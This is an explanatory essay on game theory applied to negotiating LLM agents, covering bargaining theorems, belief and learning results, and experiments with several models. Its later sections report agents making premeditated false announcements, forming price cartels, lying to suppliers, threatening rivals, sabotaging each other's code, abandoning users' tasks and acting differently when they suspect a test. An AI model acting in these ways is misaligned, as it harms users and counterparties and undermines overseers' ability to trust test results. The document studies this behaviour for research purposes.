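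The theorem covers negotiation in free-form text as well as sealed bids, so cleverer conversation would not help. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, however many messages it involves, has an equivalent in which each side reports its value to a mediator and has no reason to lie. But the theorem does not apply if trade is certain to be worthwhile. If the bike were always worth less than $40 to sellers and more than $60 to buyers, both sides would always accept a posted price of $50. The theorem also assumes that each agent serves only its owner's interests. Two agents that reported their owners' values truthfully, even when lying would get their owners a better deal, could complete every worthwhile trade, but each owner would be tempted to switch to a less honest agent.

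### The theory's warnings about beliefs

In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein used what he called the electronic mail game to show how much depends on common knowledge. In a version with two purchasing agents, A and B can place a joint order with a new supplier. If the supplier is ready and both join, each gains 3. An agent that joins alone, or joins when the supplier isn't ready, loses 4. An agent that stays out gets 0. The supplier is ready half the time, and only A can see whether it is.

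When the supplier is ready, A's system automatically emails B's. B's system automatically confirms, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, so the exchange averages about a hundred messages, yet in equilibrium neither agent ever joins.

If B has received nothing, it is 99 per cent sure that the supplier isn't ready, so it stays out. Suppose A has sent one email and received no reply. Either its email got lost, or the email arrived and B's confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because the second requires one message to get through before another fails. A therefore thinks B probably heard nothing and will stay out, in which case joining would lose A about half a point on average, so A stays out too. If B's only confirmation goes unanswered, B reasons the same way about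 A, and the argument repeats for any number of messages.

Nobody lies in this example, and both agents know that the supplier is ready, but they lack the unbroken chain of "each knows that the other knows". The confirmations cause the problem. If the system sent a single email and no replies, A would be 99 per cent sure that B had received it, and joining would be an equilibrium worth about 2.9 to A. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that people would really hold back after a long exchange.

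Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that this fragility is general. Their theorem concerns rationalizable moves, which are those left after repeatedly removing every move that is not a best reply to any belief about the other side's remaining moves. If it is common knowledge that both companies are careful, honouring and shading are both rationalizable. But an analyst can keep an agent's beliefs almost unchanged through the first hundred levels, or any other finite number, and alter the higher levels so that only shading is rationalizable, or so that only honouring is. The theorem assumes that each move would be dominant under some conceivable payoffs, however unlikely, such as a contract with a ruinous penalty for shading. Beliefs about the game's length can have similar effects. Abraham Neyman showed in 1999 that tiny departures from common knowledge of the number of rounds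 can make cooperation possible.

No test of an agent could determine its beliefs at the hundred-and-first level, so any theory that always predicts a single move here depends on something nobody can observe. A defender of the theory can reply that the two sets of beliefs are close only in a technical sense. In the same year as Rubinstein's paper, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that equilibria survive small doubts if the players are nearly certain of the facts, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on at every level. The email exchange doesn't meet this condition because whoever sent the last message thinks it probably never arrived. An announcement on a page that both agents can see each other reading would come much closer to meeting it.

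### Where a common prior could come from

Harsanyi's method also requires both agents to start with the same probabilities. The usual defence is that rational players who disagree must have seen different evidence, so their probabilities would have matched before they saw any. Economists call this assumption the Harsanyi doctrine. It is hard to apply to agents from different companies, because a language model has no probabilities until it has been trained on evidence. Its starting probabilities come from its training text, its later training and a prompt that the other agent can't read.

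A marketplace could give agents shared odds by publishing how often its members honour deals. Overlapping training text might bring two models' expectations closer together, and two copies of one model would start closer still. But the odds must also be common knowledge. Suppose A's agent correctly thinks 60 per cent of companies are careful, B's agent thinks 40 per cent are, and each knows the other's estimate. A careful B will shade, because it thinks there is at most a 40 per cent chance that A will honour the deal. A's agent can foresee this, so it shades as well, and the honest swap is lost even though A's estimate is right.

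Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have a common prior and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. This offers a way to check the common-prior assumption. If two agents openly state different odds, each accept that the other is sincere and reasons correctly, and still don't converge, they can't have started from a common prior. The check is weak for negotiators because either side may have a reason to misstate its odds.

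### Learning during the relationship

Agents that interact repeatedly may not need a common prior. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players can start with different beliefs and still end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each player assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might follow, revises them by Bayes' rule after every round, and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. The main condition is that the beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that no player gives probability zero to anything that can happen.

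The grain of truth can be very small. If A's agent gives one chance in a thousand to tit-for-tat and the rest to "always shade", one honoured shipment rules out "always shade" and leaves the agent certain of tit-for-tat. Evidence builds up more gradually when behaviour is noisier. Suppose B's agent honours either 90 per cent of deals or 50 per cent, and A's agent initially considers the two equally likely. Each honoured deal multiplies the odds in favour of the reliable type by 1.8, and after ten in a row A's agent is 99.7 per cent sure. But if A's agent initially gives zero probability to the strategy B's agent is following, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability.

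*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) notes as a corollary that, under the same conditions, the play of people who don't know one another's payoffs will come to resemble a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It is enough for each player to predict what the other side will do, without identifying its goals.

Agents can converge to an equilibrium that is bad for both of them. If both begin by expecting permanent shading, both shade, their predictions come true every month, and they earn 1 each indefinitely. Neither learns how the other would have answered an honest shipment. Patience makes the outcome harder to predict. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* gives an example in which a player would get 13 from the equilibrium of the single-round game but 15 by playing as though her payoffs were different. A very patient player in her position would not settle into that equilibrium, and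 the theorem alone doesn't determine which equilibrium of the repeated game would replace it.

John Nachbar showed in papers from 1997 and 2005 that it is hard to combine accurate prediction with optimal play. Suppose two agents play matching pennies, each following a fixed plan without randomizing and learning to predict the other. If both predicted correctly and played optimally, A, which wants the coins to match, would match B's coin every time, while B, which wants them to differ, would always avoid a match. Both can't happen, so at least one of them must be predicting wrongly or playing suboptimally.

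*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) lists four requirements that generally can't all be met together. Each player must learn to predict the other and must have a nearly best reply within the set of strategies under consideration. That set must stay the same under simple changes, such as renaming the moves, and for every randomized plan it must contain a non-random plan that the randomized one might resemble. These requirements conflict in games where neither player has a dominant move and where a player who can't randomize is guaranteed less than the minimax payoff. Matching pennies meets both conditions, but the parts swap doesn't, either with the original payoffs or with two careful companies.

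One solution is to stop relying on non-random plans. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* does this by constructing a set of strategies that contains good replies to its own members. This solution depends on players being willing to randomize, and a rational player randomizes in matching pennies only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs almost always destroy this balance, and the players then neither learn to predict each other nor reach equilibrium.

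Thomas Norman proposed a different solution in 2022. He required players to predict and reply well only along the path that play actually takes, so they can be wrong about what would have followed moves that nobody made. This removes the clash except in a class that he called MM* games. Suppose A must announce one definite move and B then makes its best reply. The game is MM* if the most A can get is less than its minimax payoff, and the same is true for B when the roles are reversed. Matching pennies is MM* because announcing heads earns A −1, less than its minimax payoff of 0. In the original parts swap, announcing "shade" earns 1, which equals the minimax payoff, so the swap is not MM* and Norman's result applies.

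A can learn B's goals and still do worse than if it had known them from the start. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) studies two players who repeat a game when only one of them knows at the outset which game it is. In one construction, the uninformed player works out the game from the other's moves, but it doesn't earn the benchmark payoff in any equilibrium. The benchmark is the average payoff it could get by knowing the game and committing to a strategy first. If it learns from outside signals instead, it can reach the benchmark, because the informed player no longer controls the evidence. A purchasing agent therefore benefits more from an independent inspection report than from the same information gathered from B's shipments.

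### Posterior sampling in place of exact best replies

The theorems of Kalai and Lehrer and of Norman assume that players calculate best replies. Language models often fail to act on the probabilities they report, and they choose their words partly at random. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, replaces the exact best reply with something closer to what such a model might do. After each round, the agent updates its posterior, the probabilities it assigns to the strategies its partner may be following. It then draws one strategy at random from the posterior and plays a best reply to it. Kang calls this posterior-sampling best response.

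Suppose A's agent is 90 per cent sure that B plays tit-for-tat and 10 per cent sure that B always shades. If the relationship is valuable enough, honouring is the best reply to tit-for-tat, so an agent that samples from these beliefs honours with probability 0.9 and shades with probability 0.1. Kang proves that, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the loss from sampling is no greater than the probability that two independent draws from the posterior differ. Here that probability is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.18, and it falls to about 0.02 when the agent is 99 per cent sure. The random choices therefore matter less as the agent learns. The agent also loses nothing by confusing two candidate strategies if each of A's plans from now on would be worth the same against either one.

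According to the main theorem, if every agent predicts the path of play ever more accurately and its replies become nearly optimal given its predictions, play will almost surely settle close to a Nash equilibrium. More precisely, for any margin ε, there is a round after which play always stays within ε of an approximate equilibrium of the remaining game, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. For posterior sampling, Kang also assumes that the agent carries out the plan it selects at each point.

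Kang argues that two agents can learn about each other even while both keep changing, because a learning agent still follows one fixed rule from histories to moves, provided that its starting beliefs, its way of updating and its way of choosing are all fixed at the outset. Its partner has to learn that rule, which stays the same even when the agent's moves change.

Kang proves a weaker result, that agents which predict only the next move and reply to it settle on an equilibrium of the single round. In the parts swap with the original payoffs, that means permanent shading, because an agent that looks only one month ahead ignores retaliation.

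In an extension, agents don't know their own payoffs and see only a noisy payoff after each round. Each agent keeps a list of payoff tables that might be its own. It draws one table and one possible partner strategy, then chooses its move as if both were correct. The convergence result still holds if the true table is on the list and the evidence gradually rules out the alternatives that would change the agent's decisions. This extension is relevant to the markets in Project Deal and Project Swap, where agents had only a rough idea of what their owners wanted. But an agent that learns this way needs feedback after every deal.

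### Results in five simulated games

Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, by having two fresh copies play each other without exchanging messages. Kang ran each setting 20 times. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds, and each further round followed with probability 0.75. The scores come from rounds 190 to 200. The five games were a prisoner's dilemma, the Bach or Stravinsky coordination game introduced earlier, a contest between two shops over price promotions, a game between a helper and a recipient who can work or shirk, and a sale in which the seller chooses the quality and the buyer decides whether to buy without seeing that choice.

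The model used three methods. In the plain version, it chose a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, which Elif Akata and colleagues introduced, it predicted the partner's next move and then chose its own. In the third, posterior sampling, the model picked a label for the partner's strategy from a short list, then ordinary code simulated the possible replies and chose the best one.

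When any equilibrium move counted as a success, all three methods scored 100 per cent in every game, except that the plain version scored 0 in the quality game. But this measure is generous, because mutual shading counts as a success just as mutual honouring does, and two players tossing coins would score about 50 per cent in every game but the promotion contest.

A second experiment set a harder target. The prompt described one cooperative equilibrium, such as honouring in every round with three rounds of retaliation after a betrayal, and told the agent to expect its partner to follow it. In a third experiment the agents had the same target but didn't know their payoffs. This table shows how often play matched the target:

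| Game | Plain and predict-then-act, payoffs known | Posterior sampling, payoffs known | Plain, payoffs unknown | Predict-then-act, payoffs unknown | Posterior sampling, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concerts | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Price promotions | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | 0% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
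| Product quality | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The very large gap between methods fits the theory's prediction that looking one move ahead isn't enough to sustain cooperation. It is weaker evidence that agents would learn to cooperate by themselves. Both copies received the same description of the target and the same encouragement to expect it, so the experimenter had in effect given them a common prior. Kang accepts this reading and treats the result as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs. The simulation code also did much of the planning, so the scores measure the model and its harness together. An agent without such code may behave more like the two simpler methods, which had the same information and almost never kept to the plan.

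### Agents that talk, mislead and stop

The proof for posterior sampling requires the partner's true strategy to be on the agent's finite list and the evidence to distinguish it from any alternative that matters. Kang argues that the lists in the experiments make this distinction easy. Every strategy on them is deterministic, one wrong prediction eliminates it, and the lists leave out other strategies that share the target's cooperative moves and punishments.

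It is less clear that the list contains B's true strategy. When both agents use posterior sampling, B's true strategy is to draw a guess about A and reply to it. A list of simple fixed strategies doesn't contain that rule unless B's draws always produce the moves of one listed strategy. This is a version of the difficulty Nachbar identified, but it may do little harm if both agents quickly settle into the same cooperative routine, as they did when the prompt encouraged it.

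A misleading partner can cause more trouble. A strategy of "tit-for-tat until a large order arrives, then shade" looks exactly like tit-for-tat until the large order. If A's list includes this strategy, earlier shipments can't rule it out, and A's agent can allow for the danger only through its starting odds. If A's list omits it, the agent becomes certain of the wrong answer. One such loss doesn't affect the long-run average in an endless game, but a company may not survive it. B's rule may also change partway through, for instance because its owner edits the prompt or installs a new model. Kang's answer to the problem of two changing learners doesn't cover that case.

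Both agents must also observe every action. A can test the parts that arrive, but it may not discover a hidden fault for months and may not be able to tell whether a bad batch was deliberate. Messages make this condition harder to meet. In principle the theory can treat each message as a move, since the recipient sees exactly what the sender wrote. But the list would then have to include strategies that depend on wording, and the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. The recipient also can't tell whether a message is true just by seeing it. If B's agent mentions a rival bidder, A's agent sees the claim but can't see whether the bidder exists. The experiments avoided these problems by allowing no communication.

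Endless repetition is the hardest condition to reconcile with ordinary business. The theory can allow for a fixed chance of stopping after each round, because a player can discount future payoffs by the chance of never reaching them. But a guarantee that play will eventually settle is useless if the relationship ends first. If the continuation probability were 0.75 from the first round, the average relationship would last four rounds. Even at 0.99, only about 15 per cent would reach round 190, where Kang's measurements begin. The experiments guaranteed 200 rounds, which would take almost 17 years at one swap a month. Agents that trade every few seconds could complete 200 rounds in under an hour, so the condition is much less demanding for automated bidding than for purchasing contracts.

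Kang also excludes MM* games, following Norman. This rules out matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, in which each side has to stay unpredictable, but keeps the parts swap and many other bargaining problems. If an excluded game is zero-sum, A can fall back on its maximin mixture. But some excluded games are not zero-sum, and in those the learning theorems do not guarantee A more than its maximin payoff.

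## The case for measuring behaviour instead of deriving it

Even a purchasing agent with accurate beliefs and a sound way of updating them may face several equilibria, and the theorems rarely determine which one it will reach. Some researchers conclude that payoffs don't determine what a language-model agent will do, and that finding out requires running particular models together in a particular setting and recording what happens. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers need such tests before deployment and can't replace them by reasoning from how a single model behaves.

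One of their games, the weakest link, shows why. Five agents working on a joint project each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If all five choose the same level *k*, each earns *k*. An agent that then raises its effort alone loses 2 per unit because the minimum stays the same, and one that lowers its effort saves 2 per unit but loses 3 because the minimum falls. All six levels are therefore equilibria, but every agent prefers level 5, and no agent has a reason to mislead the others about it.

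Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earned the full 5.00 a round. Five copies of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick earned 2.44, and five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned 0.62. The payoffs and prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

### Plans, announcements and actions

In each round of Shi and colleagues' experiment, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. After the round, the agents saw everyone's actions and payoffs and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which the harness added to the next planning prompt.

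The three models played six games in groups of five. In 18 of the 126 conditions, all five agents were copies of a single model, and in the other 108, one or two agents of one model played among agents of another. Each condition had 20 trials of ten rounds, which gives about 126,000 observations of one agent in one round. The rules given to every agent included the payoffs, but the prompts did not state the number of rounds.

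The table covers the single-model groups. It shows the share of announcements that agents broke, followed by their average payoff per round.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (order a cheap or expensive dish, split the bill) | 96.7%; 2.00 | 98.4%; 2.99 | 26.7%; 2.00 |
| El Farol bar (going out pays only if fewer than half go) | 49.3%; −0.88 | 98.6%; 0.01 | 36.6%; 0.71 |
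| Shared lake (everyone gets 0 if the total catch is too large) | 74.2%; 1.12 | 10.2%; 2.05 | 53.8%; 1.15 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers) | 29.2%; −0.73 | 65.7%; −0.38 | 61.9%; −1.39 |
| Public goods (pay into a pool that grows by half) | 25.5%; 5.15 | 87.6%; 5.38 | 19.8%; 5.59 |
| Weakest link | 15.3%; 0.62 | 25.0%; 2.44 | 0.0%; 5.00 |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Llama agents broke the most announcements in five of the six games and the fewest in the other. Claude agents broke none of theirs in the weakest-link game but 62 per cent of them in the volunteer's dilemma.

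In the cases where agents broke their announcements most often, they had nearly always planned to. Shi and colleagues count a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from what it then announced. By that measure, GPT and Llama agents in the diner's dilemma and Llama agents in the bar game premeditated more than 96 per cent of their broken announcements. The share also exceeded 90 per cent for all three models in the public-goods game. It was lower in some other cases, such as the volunteer's dilemma, where GPT agents had planned only 4.5 per cent of their broken announcements. In the rest, they changed course after hearing the others.

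The prompts may have encouraged some of this planning. They included separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two could differ. The harness also showed each agent its own plan again just before it acted. Shi and colleagues point out that a written plan is model output and may not reflect the computation that produces the action.

An agent can also cooperate by breaking an announcement, as in the diner's dilemma. The expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while the cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Because five diners split the bill equally, switching to the expensive dish adds $5 to a diner's enjoyment but only $1.20 to their share. The switch leaves them $3.80 better off whatever the others order, so the expensive dish dominates, as shading does in the parts swap. Yet each diner nets only $2 if all five order the expensive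 dish, compared with $3 if all five order the cheap one.

GPT agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. The two groups look almost identical if we only count broken announcements. These broken announcements seem to have misled the Llama agents too, because their trust in each other averaged 1.07 out of 5 even though they kept reaching the best joint outcome.

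Conversely, agents can become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the public-goods game, GPT and Claude agents acted against nearly all their announcements in the first round but fewer than one in ten in the last. The average payoff in that game is 5 plus half the average contribution, so the final payoffs imply that Claude agents were contributing about 2.1 of their 5 tokens each, while GPT agents were contributing almost nothing and announcing it.

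### One different model in the group

Mixing the models produced large differences in payoffs. When one Llama agent joined four GPT agents in the diner's dilemma and announced first, it earned 0.82 a round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. The Llama agent earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else: 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

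In groups that combined one Claude agent with four GPT agents, both models ordered the expensive dish every time and earned the same payoff, 2.00. At first, they announced the cheap dish about nine times out of ten. By the fourth round, their announcements were accurate, and their trust scores later rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 even though nobody's payoff had changed.

Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama agents treat an announcement as a commitment they can coordinate around, while GPT and Claude agents treat it as cheap talk. If so, one company's agent may treat a promise to ship good parts as binding while the other company's agent gives it little weight.

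The payoffs allow a partial check of this explanation. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so two diners' payoffs can differ only because of what they ordered. The payoffs are consistent with the GPT or Claude agents always ordering the expensive dish, and the lone Llama agent ordering the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds among GPT agents and 52 per cent among Claude agents. But in all-Llama groups, agents heard everyone announce the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one almost every time, so they can't simply have been following announcements. The result also reversed when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents: the Llama agents earned 2.85 more. A lone Llama agent clearly earned less than the others, but these results don't establish why.

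How much a mismatch matters also depends on the game. In the bar game, a lone Claude agent earned over 7 more per round than the four Llama agents in its group, but it took nothing from them, since they had stayed at home for a payoff of 0. In the weakest-link game, a lone Claude agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 1.45, compared with 5.00 among its own copies, and its partners earned about as little. Testing Claude only against itself would have greatly overestimated its earnings in that mixed group.

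### Model rankings across tasks

Zaman and colleagues tested whether a model's tendency to manipulate carries over from one task to another. They ran 13,590 scenarios with six models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the tendency did carry over, a company could find out which models tend to manipulate and avoid those, instead of testing every combination.

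The token-splitting task described earlier was one of six environments. In the others, a model argued the false side of a debate before three jurors, shared a common pool with five other villagers, sold a product that might be defective, sat on a hiring committee while secretly tied to one candidate, or sorted emails under pressure to bury some of them. Zaman and colleagues varied the prompt in five steps, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. They also varied the size of the incentive and how much the model needed manipulation to succeed.

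For each of the first five environments, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the prompt permitted it. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least when selling. When permitted to manipulate, Gemini kept almost all its tokens out of the village pool, yet gave false or misleading answers to only 19 per cent of the buyer's questions.

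This is good evidence against giving a model one manipulation score and applying it everywhere, but weaker evidence that models have no stable tendencies. With only six models, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and all ten fell between -0.60 and 0.55. Random variation also pulls such correlations towards zero, and the village ranking is based on only 18 runs per model.

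The environments also measured different things. The debate score records how often the jurors' beliefs moved, which depends on skill, while the sales score counts false and misleading answers. Two models equally willing to mislead could still differ in how well they did it.

### The language and scale of the payoffs

Translating the rules of a game leaves its payoffs unchanged, so it shouldn't affect a player who cares only about payoffs. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a three-player public-goods game in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all now old models. When the prompts gave the agents a cooperative personality, cooperation rates in the two languages differed by up to 29 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and close to zero for Mistral Large.

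Cooperation was higher in English in these games, but each average rests on only six to ten runs. The direction of the language effect is also uncertain in the prisoner's dilemma, where Huynh and colleagues sorted agents' play into standard strategies. Their main text links Vietnamese prompts with unconditional defection, but an appendix links them with unconditional cooperation and English prompts with defection. The prompt's language seems able to change an agent's behaviour, but this work doesn't establish which language makes agents more cooperative.

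Huynh and colleagues also multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or by 10. As with Demski's rescaled matching pennies, this leaves the game strategically unchanged. But GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were small, while Mistral Large defected more when they were large. In the Vietnamese version with the smallest payoffs, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misunderstood the penalties and tried to make them larger. Under a theory of rational play, that would have to count as an error, but a company whose agent made the same mistake would still bear the losses.

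### Competing vending machines

Matrix games limit what agents can do. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, each agent runs a simulated vending machine at the same location as its competitors. Each tries to make as much money as it can by stocking its machine, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices, and the agents can email each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the practices of Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models included forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds, and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

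According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic attributes the behaviours to training the models specifically for business and to resist adversarial agents, and says they disappeared when it removed this training from Opus 4.8. Andon Labs mostly confirms this. It found no cases of lying or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, it joined a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

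Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, also describes Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for example at resisting prompt injection, though additional safeguards close the gap.

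These results fit the explanation that the same training taught the earlier models both to resist cheats and to cheat, but the comparison can't establish that. At the maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this made it forget things. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower reasoning setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

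Lying returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it falsely told a supplier that "a competing distributor" was quoting less, which is the invented rival bidder from the earlier definition of manipulation. Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Test results for one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

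### Three agents in one codebase

Anthropic put three copies of one model to work on the same program. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language and didn't mention the other copies. Each model went through 120 four-hour runs.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. They had mistaken conflicting goals for hostility. Only one language could win, but no agent had instructions to harm anyone. An agent that follows the worst-case rule also starts by assuming hostility, and here that assumption helped cause the conflict it was meant to guard against.

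The conflicts ended differently depending on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, typically after the agents explained their instructions to each other. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability didn't always make agents less aggressive.

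A truce didn't necessarily serve the agents' users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to find the fastest version of the program and let the winner take over the project. In one, the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. An outcome table that recorded only "conflict" or "truce" would leave out both the Rust agent's search for favourable measures and the abandoned tasks.

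### How far a test result carries

If behaviour changes with the task, the partner and the language, that is a reason to test it, but a result from one test may not hold anywhere else. Shi and colleagues accept this and ask readers not to use their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

A company can respond by testing its agent in the setting where it will work. This can be cheap in a simple game. Shi and colleagues' experiment cost about $1,685 in model usage. But the number of conditions grows quickly with the number of models. Their design needed 126 for three models and would need 1,680 for ten, and varying the language or reasoning setting would add more. Developers would also have to repeat the tests each time a model changed. Anderson finds that, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards.

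Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 often identified its setting as a simulation. It sometimes used this to justify price-fixing, and sometimes refused to fix prices on the grounds that the simulation might punish it. Zaman and colleagues didn't measure this awareness, so it isn't clear how closely their results match how the same models behave in real use.

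When Zaman and colleagues reworded the instructions in the token-splitting and sales tasks in three ways, however, the effect of permitting manipulation instead of forbidding it stayed within 20 per cent of the original estimate. A developer may therefore not need to test every phrasing, at least in those tasks.

A more serious problem arises when other companies can read the results. If the results reveal a habit in B's agent, such as forgiving every third bad shipment, those companies can design their agents to exploit it, and B's average score against the original test partners will no longer predict how its agent performs. The worst-case guarantee avoids this problem because it holds against any opponent.

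### What theorists can still predict

Theorists can accept that behaviour varies and reply that they can often predict which way it will change. In Zaman and colleagues' token-splitting task, for example, every model except Llama 3.3 70B almost stopped lying at the highest penalty, which made lying unprofitable. Incentives that only restated an existing goal had much less effect. Standard theory predicts both results, because only the penalty changed the payoffs. Llama, the exception, was the only one of the six models that doesn't reason step by step before answering.

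Huynh and colleagues found that cooperation rose when they increased the return on contributions to the public pool. Each of the three players can contribute 10 and gets back a third of the multiplied amount, so contributing loses the player 6.33 at a multiplier of 1.1 but only 0.33 at 2.9. Keeping the money is better at every multiplier tested, so exact equilibrium theory with a known last round predicts no contributions at any of them. The observed increase fits quantal response models, in which players make mistakes more often when the mistakes lose them less money.

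Researchers can predict some regularities without a theory of payoffs. In their first five environments, Zaman and colleagues noticed that task difficulty mattered most when models could misrepresent a fact, such as a product's quality. When models could misrepresent a future action, such as a contribution to the pool, the prompt's framing of manipulation or a real penalty mattered more. They registered predictions for the email task before running it, and all three about this pattern held. The prompt's framing had about six times the effect of difficulty.

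This success is evidence that behaviour is predictable, but the pattern came from earlier measurements, not from equilibrium reasoning. The evidence also comes from only six environments. When Zaman and colleagues accounted for how results from the same environment tend to be similar, the difference between the two kinds of task was no longer statistically significant.

Theory sometimes allows several outcomes, and only a test can show which one occurs. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale price. In a single round, competition should push the price down to cost, but in a long-running market an agreement to keep prices high can also be an equilibrium. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any channel still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public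 listings.

Empirical game-theoretic analysis combines the two approaches. Researchers measure how models perform against each other, put the results in a payoff table, and then analyse which model each company would choose. Shi and colleagues' results for the diner's dilemma provide such a table. If five companies each choose a model, the entries show what one company's agent earns, with ranges where the result depends on whether the agent announces first or last.

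| The other four companies use | It uses Llama | It uses GPT | It uses Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 2.99 | 4.15 to 6.31 | 5.54 to 5.99 |
| **GPT** | 0.23 to 0.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Claude** | −0.10 to 0.02 | 2.00 to 2.01 | 2.00 |

Five companies that all used Llama would earn more than five that all used GPT or Claude. But Llama is the worst choice for any single company, whatever the other four use. If each company chose the model that earned it most, they would all drop Llama and earn about 2 each instead of 3, so choosing a model poses the same dilemma as the original game. In the weakest-link game, five companies using Claude would have no such reason to switch, because a lone GPT or Llama agent among four Claude agents earns less than 5.

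## Do agents infer each other's goals and act on what they infer?

A payoff table built from test results shows what each model earned, but not why. Suppose A's agent sends a bad shipment to B, which has honoured ten deals in a row. The agent may have misread the shipment record, or read it correctly at first and then failed to update its opinion of B. It may also believe, rightly, that B is reliable and still choose a move that doesn't fit that belief. A designer would fix each of these errors differently. One way to isolate the choice of move is to tell the agent the truth about its partner and see how it acts.

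### Haggling with the other side's limit in hand

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, did this with pairs of agents that haggled over cheap groceries. In their opening example, the buyer can get a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each should accept. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their combined gain, the surplus, is always $1.

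In Nash's theory of bargaining, the benchmark for dividing the surplus is the price that maximizes the product of the two gains. At a price *p* the buyer gains 2 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 1. The product (2 − *p*)(*p* − 1) peaks at $1.50, an even split that gives each side 50 cents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measure how far a deal departs from this benchmark by subtracting the buyer's gain from the seller's and dividing by the surplus. This "seller's advantage" is 0 at $1.50 and −0.4 at $1.30, where the seller gains 30 cents and the buyer 70.

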